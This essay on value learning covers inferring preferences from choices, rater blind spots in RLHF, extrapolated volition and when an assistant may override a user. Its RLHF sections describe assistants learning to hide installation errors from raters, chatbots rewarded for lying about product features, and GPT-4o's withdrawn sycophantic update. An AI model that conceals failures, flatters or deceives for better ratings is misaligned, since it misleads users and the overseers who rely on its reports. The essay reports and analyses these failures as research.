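The learner observes actions and looks for the values of *U* that would make those actions likely. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a score and finds behaviour that earns it. Many applications leave out the person's beliefs and assume the person knows the relevant facts.

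### A glass of bleach

Suppose someone reaches for a glass, 99.9% sure that it holds water, but it holds bleach. Drinking water is worth +1 to them, drinking bleach is worth −100, and not drinking is worth 0. Given their beliefs, the expected value of drinking is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−100) = 0.899, which is higher than the 0 for not drinking. The model predicts a 71% chance that they drink if α is 1, and a 99% chance if α is 5.

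An AI system in the kitchen saw someone fill the glass and is 99% sure that it holds bleach. Given its beliefs, the expected value of drinking is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −98.99. If the system assumes that the person shares its beliefs, it will calculate that someone with ordinary values would almost never reach for the glass. With an α of 1, the chance is about 1 in 10⁴³. The person's action is far more likely if they like bleach. Even if the system started out thinking that only one person in a million likes bleach as much as water, it would now be almost certain that this person does, and it might pour them more bleach.

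A system that allows for the false belief would learn almost nothing about whether the person likes bleach. Someone with ordinary values who thinks the glass holds water has a 71% chance of drinking, and someone who likes bleach as much as water has a 73% chance, so the odds that the person likes bleach stay at about one in a million. The system can then keep the person's values and replace their belief with its own. This gives drinking a value of −98.99, so the system should shout a warning.

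This correction is as modest as telling Lonnie that he is dehydrated. It is also a very small version of extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI systems should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. An actualist can accept the correction too, for the same reason as in the polluted river case.

The correction is only as reliable as the learner's own beliefs. If the glass held water after all, the system has spoiled a drink unnecessarily. A learner's mistaken beliefs about what happened can also distort the values it infers. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) works out how this distortion arises, in addition to the error from having too little data.

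The system also has to find out what the person believes. Sometimes there are clues, such as whether the person was in the room when someone poured the bleach. Otherwise the system has to infer beliefs and values together from the same actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that cognitive scientists have developed to do this, which treat people as planners who may be acting on false beliefs. These scientists began by studying how people infer what others think and want.

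### Doughnuts and the vegetarian café

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) is an early statement of this approach to value learning. Its model of choice includes two human failings, which are having false or uncertain beliefs and making plans but later abandoning them. The model represents the second by dividing the value of a future outcome by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* is how steeply the person discounts the future. Someone with a *k* of 1 per day would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to them now. But they would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, because these are worth $3.44 and $3.23 to them now. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

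The test case is a small street map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. A walker takes the shortest route towards the café, reaches a doughnut shop just before it, and goes in. If he had wanted doughnuts all along, he would have had no reason to walk past the branch nearer his starting point. One explanation the model allows is that he values the café more but failed to foresee how tempting doughnuts would be from a few steps away.

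A second walker reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnuts but passes the noodle shop, which is closed. She may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. A few observations can't settle which explanation is right, so the system gives each a probability.

Evans and his co-authors then checked whether people draw the same conclusions as the model. They told 120 people that the walkers knew all about the restaurants, and these people rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. Another 71 people, who weren't told this, wrote their own explanations, citing false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model's three highest-scoring kinds of explanation matched theirs. In the last experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once. 54% of them inferred that the person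 preferred the café, and the model gave this a probability of 59%. A model without temptation would have inferred a preference for doughnuts.

The 54% figure has a margin of error of 7 points, so it doesn't establish that most people would favour the café. It does show that many people don't assume that what someone chooses most often is what they want most. But the walkers were fictional, so the experiments could only compare the model with human judgement, not with what anyone actually wanted. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority for later work.

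### The same behaviour, opposite desires

A system that can explain any choice as a mistake can explain the same behaviour in too many ways. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function, which describes what they want, and a planner, which covers all the reasoning, good and bad, that turns wants into actions. A learner sees only the actions, and for any set of wants, some planner would produce those same actions.

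Suppose Omar always chooses tea over coffee, coffee over water, and tea over water. All of these explanations fit:

| What Omar wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Tea most, then coffee, then water | He picks what he wants most |
| Water most, then coffee, then tea | He picks what he wants least |
| Nothing in particular | He follows a fixed habit |

Watching Omar for longer won't help. The proof already assumes that the learner can predict what he would do in every situation.

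Scientists usually deal with this problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the wants and the planner. But some absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. One is that Omar wants nothing and just does what he does. Another is that he wants, above all, to do exactly what he does. Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image that reverses all the wants and the way of choosing, and its program is hardly longer because it only adds two minus signs.

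These results hold for any programming language that can express such simple operations briefly, though someone could invent a strange language in which they fail. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the true explanation of a person is much more complicated than the absurd ones, because it would have to describe every bias in detail. For example, experimenters have found that people change how much they will pay for things after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper has to include facts like these, so anyone who favors simpler explanations has a reason to reject it.

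An obvious test in the bleach case is to tell the person what is in the glass. If they put it down, they probably didn't want bleach. This works if they act sensibly on their beliefs. But someone who valued bleach at +100 and water at −1, and always did whatever they expected to like least, would also reach for the glass when they thought it held water and put it down on hearing that it held bleach.

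### Adding assumptions and other evidence

Nobody believes this person exists, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't argue otherwise. They point out that people constantly judge each other's desires and mistakes, and often agree. Since behaviour alone can't support these judgements, people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and propose building them into AI systems.

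Even a weak assumption, such as that people mostly try to get what they want, rules out the mirror images. Armstrong and Mindermann find one approach promising, which is to start with a planner that is rational apart from random errors, then adjust it to fit a person who makes systematic errors. Such assumptions can help. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), which studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning, cites several earlier studies in which observing people who were uncertain, or modelling how they fell short of the best choice, improved the inference.

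Another reply is to look at how a person reaches a decision as well as what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a full house, a very strong hand that loses only if her opponent, Bob, holds the two remaining tens. She calls, perhaps because she wants the money and trusts the odds, or perhaps because she is in love with Bob, wants him to win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Opposite desires combined with different beliefs lead to the same move. If the player were a computer program, we might be able to tell which desire it had from its code, because one version would calculate from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. But we would still need to know what each part of the code stood for, and that is much harder to work out for a brain.

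In practice, it would be easier to watch how she plays when she knows what Bob holds. This assumes that she isn't trying to get what she likes least, which is a safe assumption.

The more difficult assumptions are about what counts as a desire and what counts as a mistake. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. They think a system could predict this person's behaviour very well and still fail to identify what the person values. Many people would agree, but Heathwood would give the cravings some weight, because they are genuine attractions. More data about smoking can't settle this disagreement, so an engineer who tells the system to treat cravings as errors takes a side in a dispute about well-being, perhaps without noticing.

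### Raters who see only part of the work

Developers of today's language models rely heavily on ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two examples of what an AI did and say which is better. Developers use these comparisons to fit a scoring model, then train the AI to earn high scores. Raters can only judge what they think the AI did, but the standard method treats their ratings as judgments of what it actually did.

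*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when raters see only part of an AI's work. In a hypothetical example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads a log of the results. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

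Suppose the rater values an untried installation at 0, an openly reported failure at −4, and a hidden failure at −6. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log hides a failure, she values a silent log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6, so she prefers it to an honest error message, and training teaches the assistant to hide its errors. If she puts the chance at 90%, she values a silent log at −5.4 and prefers the honest message.

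A rater's suspicion can also teach the assistant to do things she doesn't want. In another example from Lang and colleagues, the assistant's normal settings print nothing when an installation succeeds. A rater who suspects that silence means the assistant skipped the job will prefer long, detailed logs, even though she would rather not read them. The assistant then learns to produce them. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends her whole weekly meeting proving that she worked hard, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

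They prove that these are the only ways the standard method can go wrong in a broad class of cases, where what the rater sees depends on what happened and not on chance. If training favours a worse way of working over the best one, the AI must be making raters overestimate its work more than the best way would, or doing worse work to stop them underestimating it, or both. The AI doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone, because training rewards whatever looks good.

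The person with the glass of bleach was just unlucky, but the AI affects what the rater sees, so training can favour behaviour that gives her false beliefs. Collecting more ratings of the same kind will only teach the AI more precisely what impresses her.

### Modelling what the rater believed

As in the kitchen example, a learner that knows what the rater believed can correct for her mistakes by treating her rating as a judgement of what she thought had happened. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simple simulations, with a simulated rater whose beliefs they specified. The standard method found the best way of working in none of the four, while the method that took account of the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of these three successes to luck, because the ratings were consistent with more than one set of values.

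The remaining failure shows that knowing a rater's beliefs isn't always enough to learn what she wants. When an installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors. The rater can't tell the two cases apart, so her choices never reveal how much she would mind the command. A learner with unlimited ratings and perfect knowledge of her beliefs could still conclude that she loves the command.

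Lang and colleagues prove that when the ratings leave no such gap, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs lead the method to only small mistakes about her values. This matters because nobody could describe a real rater's beliefs exactly.

Lang and Forré (2025) develop the idea further in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They think it unrealistic that raters assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events, so they represent a rater's belief as a list of the features she thinks are present, such as whether a piece of code is simple or has a security flaw. Her rating is the sum of the values she gives to those features. They describe an early experiment in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. If the learner knew that the raters thought the hand had grasped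 the ball, it could attribute their approval to grasping the ball rather than to hovering in front of it.

In one of their examples, a rater gives 5 points to a working piece of code because she doesn't notice its security flaw. If a learner detects the flaw and assumes that she saw it too, it will infer that she doesn't mind such flaws. If it instead accounts for her missing the flaw, it will infer only that working code is worth 5 points to her. It still can't determine what she thinks of security flaws, and might even guess that she likes them.

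Suppose she rates another piece of working code, notices the flaw in it, and gives it −3. The learner can infer that a flaw is worth −8 to her, since 5 − 8 = −3. It can then correct the first piece's score from 5 to −3. This works even if she never finds the flaw she missed, as long as she sometimes recognises a flaw of that kind.

To use this method outside toy examples, researchers have to find out which features real raters care about and which ones they miss. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal workings of a large AI model to represent the features, and a weaker version of the model to imitate the rater. The weaker version might be the same model from earlier in its training, or the same model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator. Lang and Forré call this part of the proposal speculative, and their paper contains no experiments. The imitation would need to share the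 rater's blind spots, but an AI that misses subtle bugs may not miss the same ones that people do.

Raters can also be wrong about what an AI can do. A rater may prefer a robot's shortcut along a narrow ledge because she thinks the robot can keep its balance, when it often falls. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) shows, with a mathematical proof and simulations, that such mistaken beliefs can lead to worse behaviour after training. In its human study, giving participants different information beforehand changed both what they believed about the AI and which behaviour they preferred. This suggests that developers could improve ratings by briefing raters properly, which would be much simpler than modelling their mistakes. But the study didn't train an AI from start to finish on briefed raters' judgements, so it doesn't show how much better the result would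 be.

### False beliefs, oversights and muddled wants

Railton attributed his mistaken desires to ignorance, confusion and lack of consideration. The choice model handles some of these faults much better than others.

Ignorance is the easiest to include, because the formula already includes the person's beliefs. If the system learns that the tenant doesn't know about the noisy bar downstairs, it only has to change one probability. It can handle some confusion the same way, for example by representing the roulette player's bad reasoning as a belief that black is more likely than it is.

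People's failure to consider what they know is harder to include. If anyone asked, the woman who accepted the yacht trip would say that boats make her sick. The system could treat her as if she had forgotten, but it would then need to predict when she will remember. Evans and colleagues could model their first walker because they had a precise theory of how he fails to foresee temptation. No comparable theory covers everything people fail to consider. Without one, a system may treat her choice as random noise, which does little harm if she makes it only once. But if she accepts an invitation every summer because she thinks of the sunshine and not the seasickness, the system will probably conclude that she doesn't much mind being sick.

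The model works least well for people who are confused about what they want, because it assumes that their choices reveal definite values. When Clara applies for her fellowship, the system can correct her belief about the learned society, but it also has to decide whether she values the letters after her name or the esteem of scholars. Her application is consistent with both, and she may never have asked herself which she values. The system will help her apply if it decides that she values the letters, but will warn her if it decides that she values the esteem.

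Lang and Forré list three obstacles to learning from raters, who may not see everything, may not understand what they see, and may not have full access to their own values. They model the first two in detail. On the third, they note that researchers usually ask people to compare options, on the assumption that people's choices reflect values they can't put into numbers. In their main analysis, Lang and Forré assume that raters can score what they think they see.

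That assumption is reasonable for someone who can't say how much more they like tea than coffee but always picks tea. It fails for Priya, who prefers surgery or general practice depending on whether she met the grieving family or the recovered patients first. Her beliefs are accurate and she has overlooked nothing. A system that observes her choices after only one order of meetings will infer a clear preference for one career. If it could observe her choices after both orders, it might average them and infer that she is indifferent, though she would never be indifferent after either one.

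## Whether AI systems should follow actual or idealised preferences

An AI system that can distinguish what people want from what they mistakenly ask for still needs a rule for what to do when the two differ. It could do what people ask, or what they would ask if they knew more. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay about what goal to give an AI far more capable than any person, is the best-known argument for the second option.

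### Fred's diamond

Yudkowsky imagines two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there. His helper knows it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B.

The helper could tell Fred where the diamond is, open both boxes, hand him box B, burn box A, or quietly move the diamond into box A. The helper could also let him choose badly so that he takes more care next time. Nearly all of these actions could end with Fred holding the diamond, but only some leave the choice to him.

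Extrapolating someone's volition means predicting what they would choose if they were improved in certain ways. Yudkowsky's formula is what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Fred's boxes illustrate knowing more. Thinking faster covers plans that a person would improve with another week to work on them. Growing up together means predicting how people would change one another's minds, since nobody forms their views alone.

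Railton's proposal adds only knowledge, imagination and sound reasoning. Yudkowsky goes further and also imagines us as the people we wish we were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. If he hated less, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, even though no fact about Steve would have changed Fred's mind.

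He describes three ways an extrapolation can become less trustworthy. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. *Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is, as with Priya's choice between surgery and general practice. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as with Bykvist's bachelor, who will have regrets whether or not he marries.

All three should weaken a reason to act more than a reason to hold back. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the uncertainty gets too large, the AI should stop and call a programmer instead of guessing.

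The proposal is "coherent" because it combines the extrapolated wishes of all humanity and acts where they agree. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people can outweigh a weak, muddled wish held by 60%, so agreement is not decided by simple majority. Yudkowsky was already revising these rules as he wrote the essay, and he says in it that they may not belong in the starting procedure.

He intended the procedure to work out what kind of AI or other arrangement humanity would want and then give way to it, not to manage people's lives. He wanted a way out in case the programmers' own moral views were wrong.

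Yudkowsky gives almost the opposite advice for everyday help between people. A friend shouldn't extrapolate Fred's wishes beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and are too ready to interfere for someone's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should defer to him. Yudkowsky exempts genies from this rule, and thinks a genie that warns Fred about a deadly wish and then grants it has not helped Fred. The exemption makes sense for something that predicts people far better than a friend can, so an AI system should get it only if it predicts that well, however powerful it is.

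### An estimate instead of a definition

A system that combines everyone's extrapolated wishes must first extrapolate each person's. That step faces the four problems Sobel raised for ideal advisers, who may disagree with each other, misremember the lives they are comparing, go mad, or think their actual selves would be better off dead.

Defenders of extrapolated volition reply that an AI system needs only an estimate of a person's good that is accurate enough to act on, not a definition, which would have to give a believable answer in every case.

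The reply is right about precision. A system can decide whether to warn Lonnie about milk even if nobody can rank the fisherman's life against the film star's. But there must be something for it to estimate. A chess program can estimate how good a position is because the rules determine who has won, so programmers can check its estimates against finished games. Nobody has such a rule for judging a life. If a person's good is what an ideal adviser would recommend, then any doubt about whether there could be such an adviser is also a doubt about the estimate. If it is pleasure, or the satisfaction of actual desires, then extrapolated wishes are only evidence of it, and someone has to show that they are better evidence than the person's own answer. The reply works best where all the theories agree, as they do about the milk and the glass of bleach.

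One version of the proposal borrows the idea of a parliament from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different moments and along different paths, and let them vote on decisions and trade votes. Its defenders claim that this avoids three of Sobel's four objections.

It does offer a way to deal with disagreement, and trading votes improves on a simple count. Suppose seven informed Priyas vote four to three for surgery over general practice, and four to three for living in the city over the country. One who voted for surgery cares far more about living in the country, and one who voted for general practice cares far more about her work than about living in the city. If the first agrees to vote for general practice and the second for the country, both options win four to three, and each of the two gets what matters more to her.

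However, as with a simple vote, the result depends on who the members are. If most of the lives open to someone would drive them mad, most members chosen at random would be mad. The members might also vote in their own interest, for example for whatever would make the actual Priya most like them.

The parliament avoids the problems of memory and madness because no member has to live more than one life. For the same reason, no member can compare her life with the others from experience, as the adviser was supposed to do. A Priya who became a nun knows only from reports what it is like to be a soldier.

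The fourth objection remains, as the proposal's defenders admit. Suppose an informed Priya rates her own life at 90 and considers a life rated at 60 that her actual self could have. For her it would be a loss of 30, and people tend to feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. For the actual Priya, whose life now rates 40, it would be a gain of 20. A sensible remedy is to ask each member to predict how the actual person would find a life, not how she herself would feel about moving into it. A single adviser could follow the same instruction, so this remedy doesn't require several members.

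### Approval now and approval later

No current AI system acts on the collective judgement of its user's possible selves, but developers face a smaller version of the problem when they decide whether to train a system on people's immediate opinions of an answer or on their opinions once they know its consequences.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that the company withdrew within days. The update made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

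Before launching the new version of GPT-4o, OpenAI tested it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' response, began the release on 24 April 2025, and started to reverse it four days later. In its first post on the episode, which Willison quoted at the time in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

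OpenAI had changed several things at once and gave no figures, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. It is also unclear whether the users who had liked the new version changed their minds, because the company made the later judgement from its own checks and user feedback.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, obtained both judgements from the same people. They start from the idea that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can distort the prediction. In simplified form:

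immediate value = b(s₁)U(s₁) + b(s₂)U(s₂) + …

hindsight value = w(s₁)U(s₁) + w(s₂)U(s₂) + …

Here *U(s)* is how well things turn out for the user if the world is in state *s*, *b(s)* is the probability the user gives that state after talking to the chatbot, and *w(s)* is the probability given by a separate model that hasn't seen the conversation.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. The right television would be worth +1 to her, the wrong one −1, and no purchase 0. If the shop's chatbot falsely tells her that one model has 8K, and she is 95% sure this is true, the expected value to her of buying it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. She gives the chatbot a high rating and buys a television that is actually worth −1 to her. If the chatbot tells her the truth, she buys nothing, and the expected and actual values are both 0. Training on immediate ratings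 therefore rewards the chatbot for lying, whereas it would be rewarded for telling the truth if customers rated it in hindsight.

Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. A large language model plays the customer, decides what to buy, sees a simulated outcome and then rates the chatbot. In their simulated shop, training on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction while the real value of their choices fell below zero, but training on ratings given after the simulated outcome raised both.

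They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each person had to shop for a product with a required feature and could ask a chatbot about the features and the price. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

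| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, so a developer who saw only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's first ratings and the real value of what they chose.

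The result is clear partly because the researchers told people what to want. A buyer who returned a television without 8K regretted the purchase because they had corrected a false belief, and nothing else about them had changed. The same is true of Fred and the boxes. People choosing a career aren't given a list of required features, so their regrets about it are harder to interpret.

Simulated hindsight also depends on the simulation's accuracy. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading people. That removes one incentive to deceive, but the errors can still lead to bad advice. If the simulation wrongly predicted that everyone tires of a quiet life, training would produce a chatbot that talks people like Marek out of cottages they would have loved.

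### Regret in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real use. The research team, which included staff of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude, used other AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

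Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations. But moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In some cases Claude confirmed people's stories of being persecuted, and in others it wrote messages for people to send to partners and relatives, apparently word for word.

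To find out whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms were rated thumbs-up more often than average.

The pattern changed when a conversation contained signs that the harm had already happened. Approval was still above average among people who had adopted a false belief, but well below average among those who had acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs. Some people in the December conversations had sent a message that Claude drafted, then immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

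The low ratings are less informative than they look, because the classifier used expressions of regret as one of its signs that harm had happened, and people who say they regret taking advice tend to rate it badly. Some of the regret may also have come from bad luck, since a recipient can block the sender even when the message was worth sending. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply.

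The high ratings from people who had adopted false beliefs matter more for the choice between immediate and later approval, because later approval corrects only the mistakes that people discover. Most of these people kept their false beliefs and expressed no regret, so they might have given the same thumbs-up if asked again a month later. Liang's shoppers changed their ratings because someone told them about the missing feature, but nobody had told these users they were wrong.

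Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a scoring model that developers fit to people's comparisons of replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over someone's judgement, and sampled 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest didn't change the rate of this behaviour much. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and its scores seem not to have reflected users' apparent liking for such conversations, but they didn't correct for it either.

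### What developers say they aim at

Developers no longer claim to give people whatever they approve of at the time. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. When OpenAI announced one version, it said its models should help users "make their own best decisions" by working to understand their goals, clarifying their assumptions and giving critical feedback where appropriate. After the GPT-4o episode, the company also promised to hold back a launch if staff found problems with a model's behaviour, even if tests on users looked good.

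The phrase "their own best decisions" reflects both sides of the dispute. The decision belongs to the user, but "best" implies a standard that the user can fail to meet. The phrase doesn't specify whether that standard is what the user would want if better informed or something else. In practice, the user's actual instructions still carry much of their weight, because users and developers can override most of the Spec's guidelines within limits that OpenAI sets.

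Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's constitution* (January 2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and other contributors. Carlsmith is the philosopher who doubts that an idealised self can have the authority some people hope for. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training, though Claude may not always live up to it.

Sharma and colleagues take a firmer position. They think people have to discover their own values, so an AI system that substitutes its judgement for the user's "risks disempowering them", even if it is meant to help. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The assistant could mislead them about whether the forest contains endangered species, or press them to rank jobs above wildlife. Correcting a false belief about the species would help them, but deciding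 the ranking for them would not. This is close to Sobel's rationale for idealising, which supports giving people an accurate picture of their options but not giving them new ideals.

### Acting on a guess

A theory of well-being isn't enough to establish when anyone may overrule a person. Even if Ana's good is whatever she would want if she were better informed, an assistant that acts on this has only its own guess about what she would want.

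Suppose Ana tells an assistant to buy a non-refundable train ticket to Bath for Saturday. Her calendar shows that her quartet is playing at a wedding in Bristol that day, and the assistant estimates a 90% chance that she has confused the two cities. A ticket to the wrong city would leave her 50 points worse off, and the time lost to answering a question would leave her 1 point worse off.

- If the assistant obeys, the expected cost is 0.9 × 50 = 45.
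- If it buys a ticket to Bristol instead, the expected cost is 0.1 × 50 = 5.
- If it asks her, and she answers correctly, the cost is 1.

Asking her is the best option, and overriding her is much better than obeying her. With these figures, the assistant should override her without asking only if it assigns the mistake a probability above 98%, and obey without asking only if that probability is below 2%. These thresholds depend on the assistant's probabilities being accurate. A system that is wrong one time in ten when it assigns a probability of 99% would override people far too often.

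Scale makes such errors more serious. Sharma and colleagues use 100 million conversations a day as an illustrative figure for a chatbot. If that chatbot overrode people in one conversation in a thousand and was right 95% of the time, it would wrongly overrule 5,000 people every day. A friend with bad judgement affects only a few people, who can check with others, but a widely used system may make the same wrong guess about everyone who shares some unusual trait. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality can't capture every preference among the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. A single theory of what people would want if they knew more can't capture every preference either.

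Defenders of idealising can point out that obeying people also involves guesswork, since every request needs interpretation, and an assistant shouldn't hand bleach to someone who asks for it by mistake. But if an assistant obeys a clear request that turns out to be mistaken, the person who made it can usually recognise the mistake as their own and correct it. They may not know there was anything to correct if the assistant acts instead on what it thinks they would have wanted.

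### Systems that change what people want

An AI system can also satisfy people by changing their preferences. Suppose Nadia likes documentaries, and a video app can give her 6 points of satisfaction a day by showing them. If it shows her short clips instead, she will get only 2 points a day for the first 20 days, but she will then prefer clips, which can give her 9 points a day. Over 100 days, documentaries would give her 600 points, and clips would give her 40 + 720 = 760.

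A system built to maximise her total satisfaction would therefore change her taste, and she would be better off according to a theory that counts the desires she has at each time. An actualist can object only if Nadia has some other desire that the change frustrates, such as a desire not to be manipulated. Her later ratings don't reveal a problem, because by then she likes clips. Liang and colleagues assume in their formulas that the user's preferences stay fixed, so training on hindsight can't penalise the change.

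Idealising doesn't solve this by itself. A system that tries to satisfy the preferences of a better-informed Nadia still has to choose between Nadia on the first day and Nadia on the hundredth. Both may know all about the app and still disagree, like the two fully informed selves in Bykvist's marriage case. Always siding with the earlier Nadia would rule out changes that people are right to welcome, such as learning to love opera. But if the system always sided with the later Nadia, it could shape the preferences it had to satisfy.

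A reasonable test is whether Nadia would agree to the change now if she knew what the app would do and why. Someone who takes singing lessons usually knows the lessons may change what she enjoys, and wants them partly for that reason. An app that hides its aim because Nadia would object fails the test. The test has limits, since a person can't always know beforehand what a change would be like, as in Paul's example of becoming a vampire.

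Some evidence suggests that AI systems influence people in this way. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote with the help of an opinionated language model, and the opinions in their texts shifted. This doesn't show that the change lasted or that the writers would have objected to it.

### Rules for a role

Some critics of preference-based methods propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their roles rather than people's actual or idealised preferences. The people a system affects would help to agree on its norms.

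People already rely on such norms with each other. A pharmacist who refuses to sell two drugs that are dangerous together doesn't need to know what an idealised version of the customer would want. A librarian fetches the book a reader asks for, even if another would do the reader more good. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about doctors, who control patients' access to medicines and much of what patients understand about their own health. Medicine deals with this through ethics training and principles that require doctors both to respect patients' choices and to act in their interests.

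This approach has two advantages over extrapolating each person's wishes. The rules are public, so people can argue about them and know what to expect, and a system needs much less information about the person to follow them. But the rules still depend on some view of what is good for people. The pharmacist's rule makes sense because hardly anyone wants to be poisoned, and whoever writes the rule has to decide what to do about the rare exceptions. A general-purpose chatbot also has no single role. It may act as someone's tutor, accountant and confidant in one afternoon, and a good confidant wouldn't correct every mistake that a tutor should.

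Role norms are therefore a way to decide how much of a person's good a particular helper should be concerned with. They don't compete with a theory of well-being the way actualism and idealising compete with each other.

### Five responses to a suspected mistake

The possible responses to a suspected mistake differ in how much the system has to know about the person. In Ana's case:

| Response | What the assistant does | What it has to get right | The cost if it is wrong |
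|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Mentions the wedding in Bristol | That the fact is true and might matter to her | A few seconds |
| Ask | Asks whether she meant Bristol | That she might be mistaken | An unnecessary question |
| Delay | Waits until evening to buy the ticket | That waiting will help her think and do little harm | A higher fare |
| Refuse | Won't buy the ticket | That the trip is bad enough for her to justify ignoring her request | She has to buy it herself |
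| Override | Buys a ticket to Bristol | What she would want instead | She has the wrong ticket and may not know it |

Informing people relies less on a model of them than the other responses do, but it still relies on one, because someone has to choose which facts to mention and how to present them. As Velleman points out, the same facts can be represented in different ways. An assistant that shows Tom a crash video whenever he mentions motorbikes may describe this as informing him, but it is closer to pressuring him.

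Asking works only if the person can recognise the mistake. If Ana has confused the two cities, mentioning both will probably be enough. A person who believes that the neighbours are spying on him will answer as confidently as he asked, so he needs evidence against the belief rather than a request to confirm it. Constant questions also annoy people, who may start to agree without reading them.

Delay suits people who are tired, angry or carried away. It gives Ana a chance to sleep on the job offer after her quarrel with the cellist, but Clara would get no new information about her learned society by waiting. A delay that the person asked for in advance needs the least justification. Someone who knows he regrets the messages he sends after midnight could tell his assistant to hold them until morning.

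If an AI system relies on a rule such as the pharmacist's, it can refuse a request without claiming to know what the person would really want. The person remains free to go elsewhere, unless the system controls the only way to get what they want. In that case, refusing may amount to overriding them.

Overriding a person's actual preference requires by far the most knowledge, because the system has to identify a better option as well as a mistake. It is easiest to justify when the harm would be grave and irreversible, there is no time to ask, and the person would agree as soon as they heard the reason. Knocking the glass of bleach out of someone's hand meets all these conditions. It also only prevents something, which requires less confidence than choosing a new course for the person, as in Yudkowsky's example of the cheesecakes.

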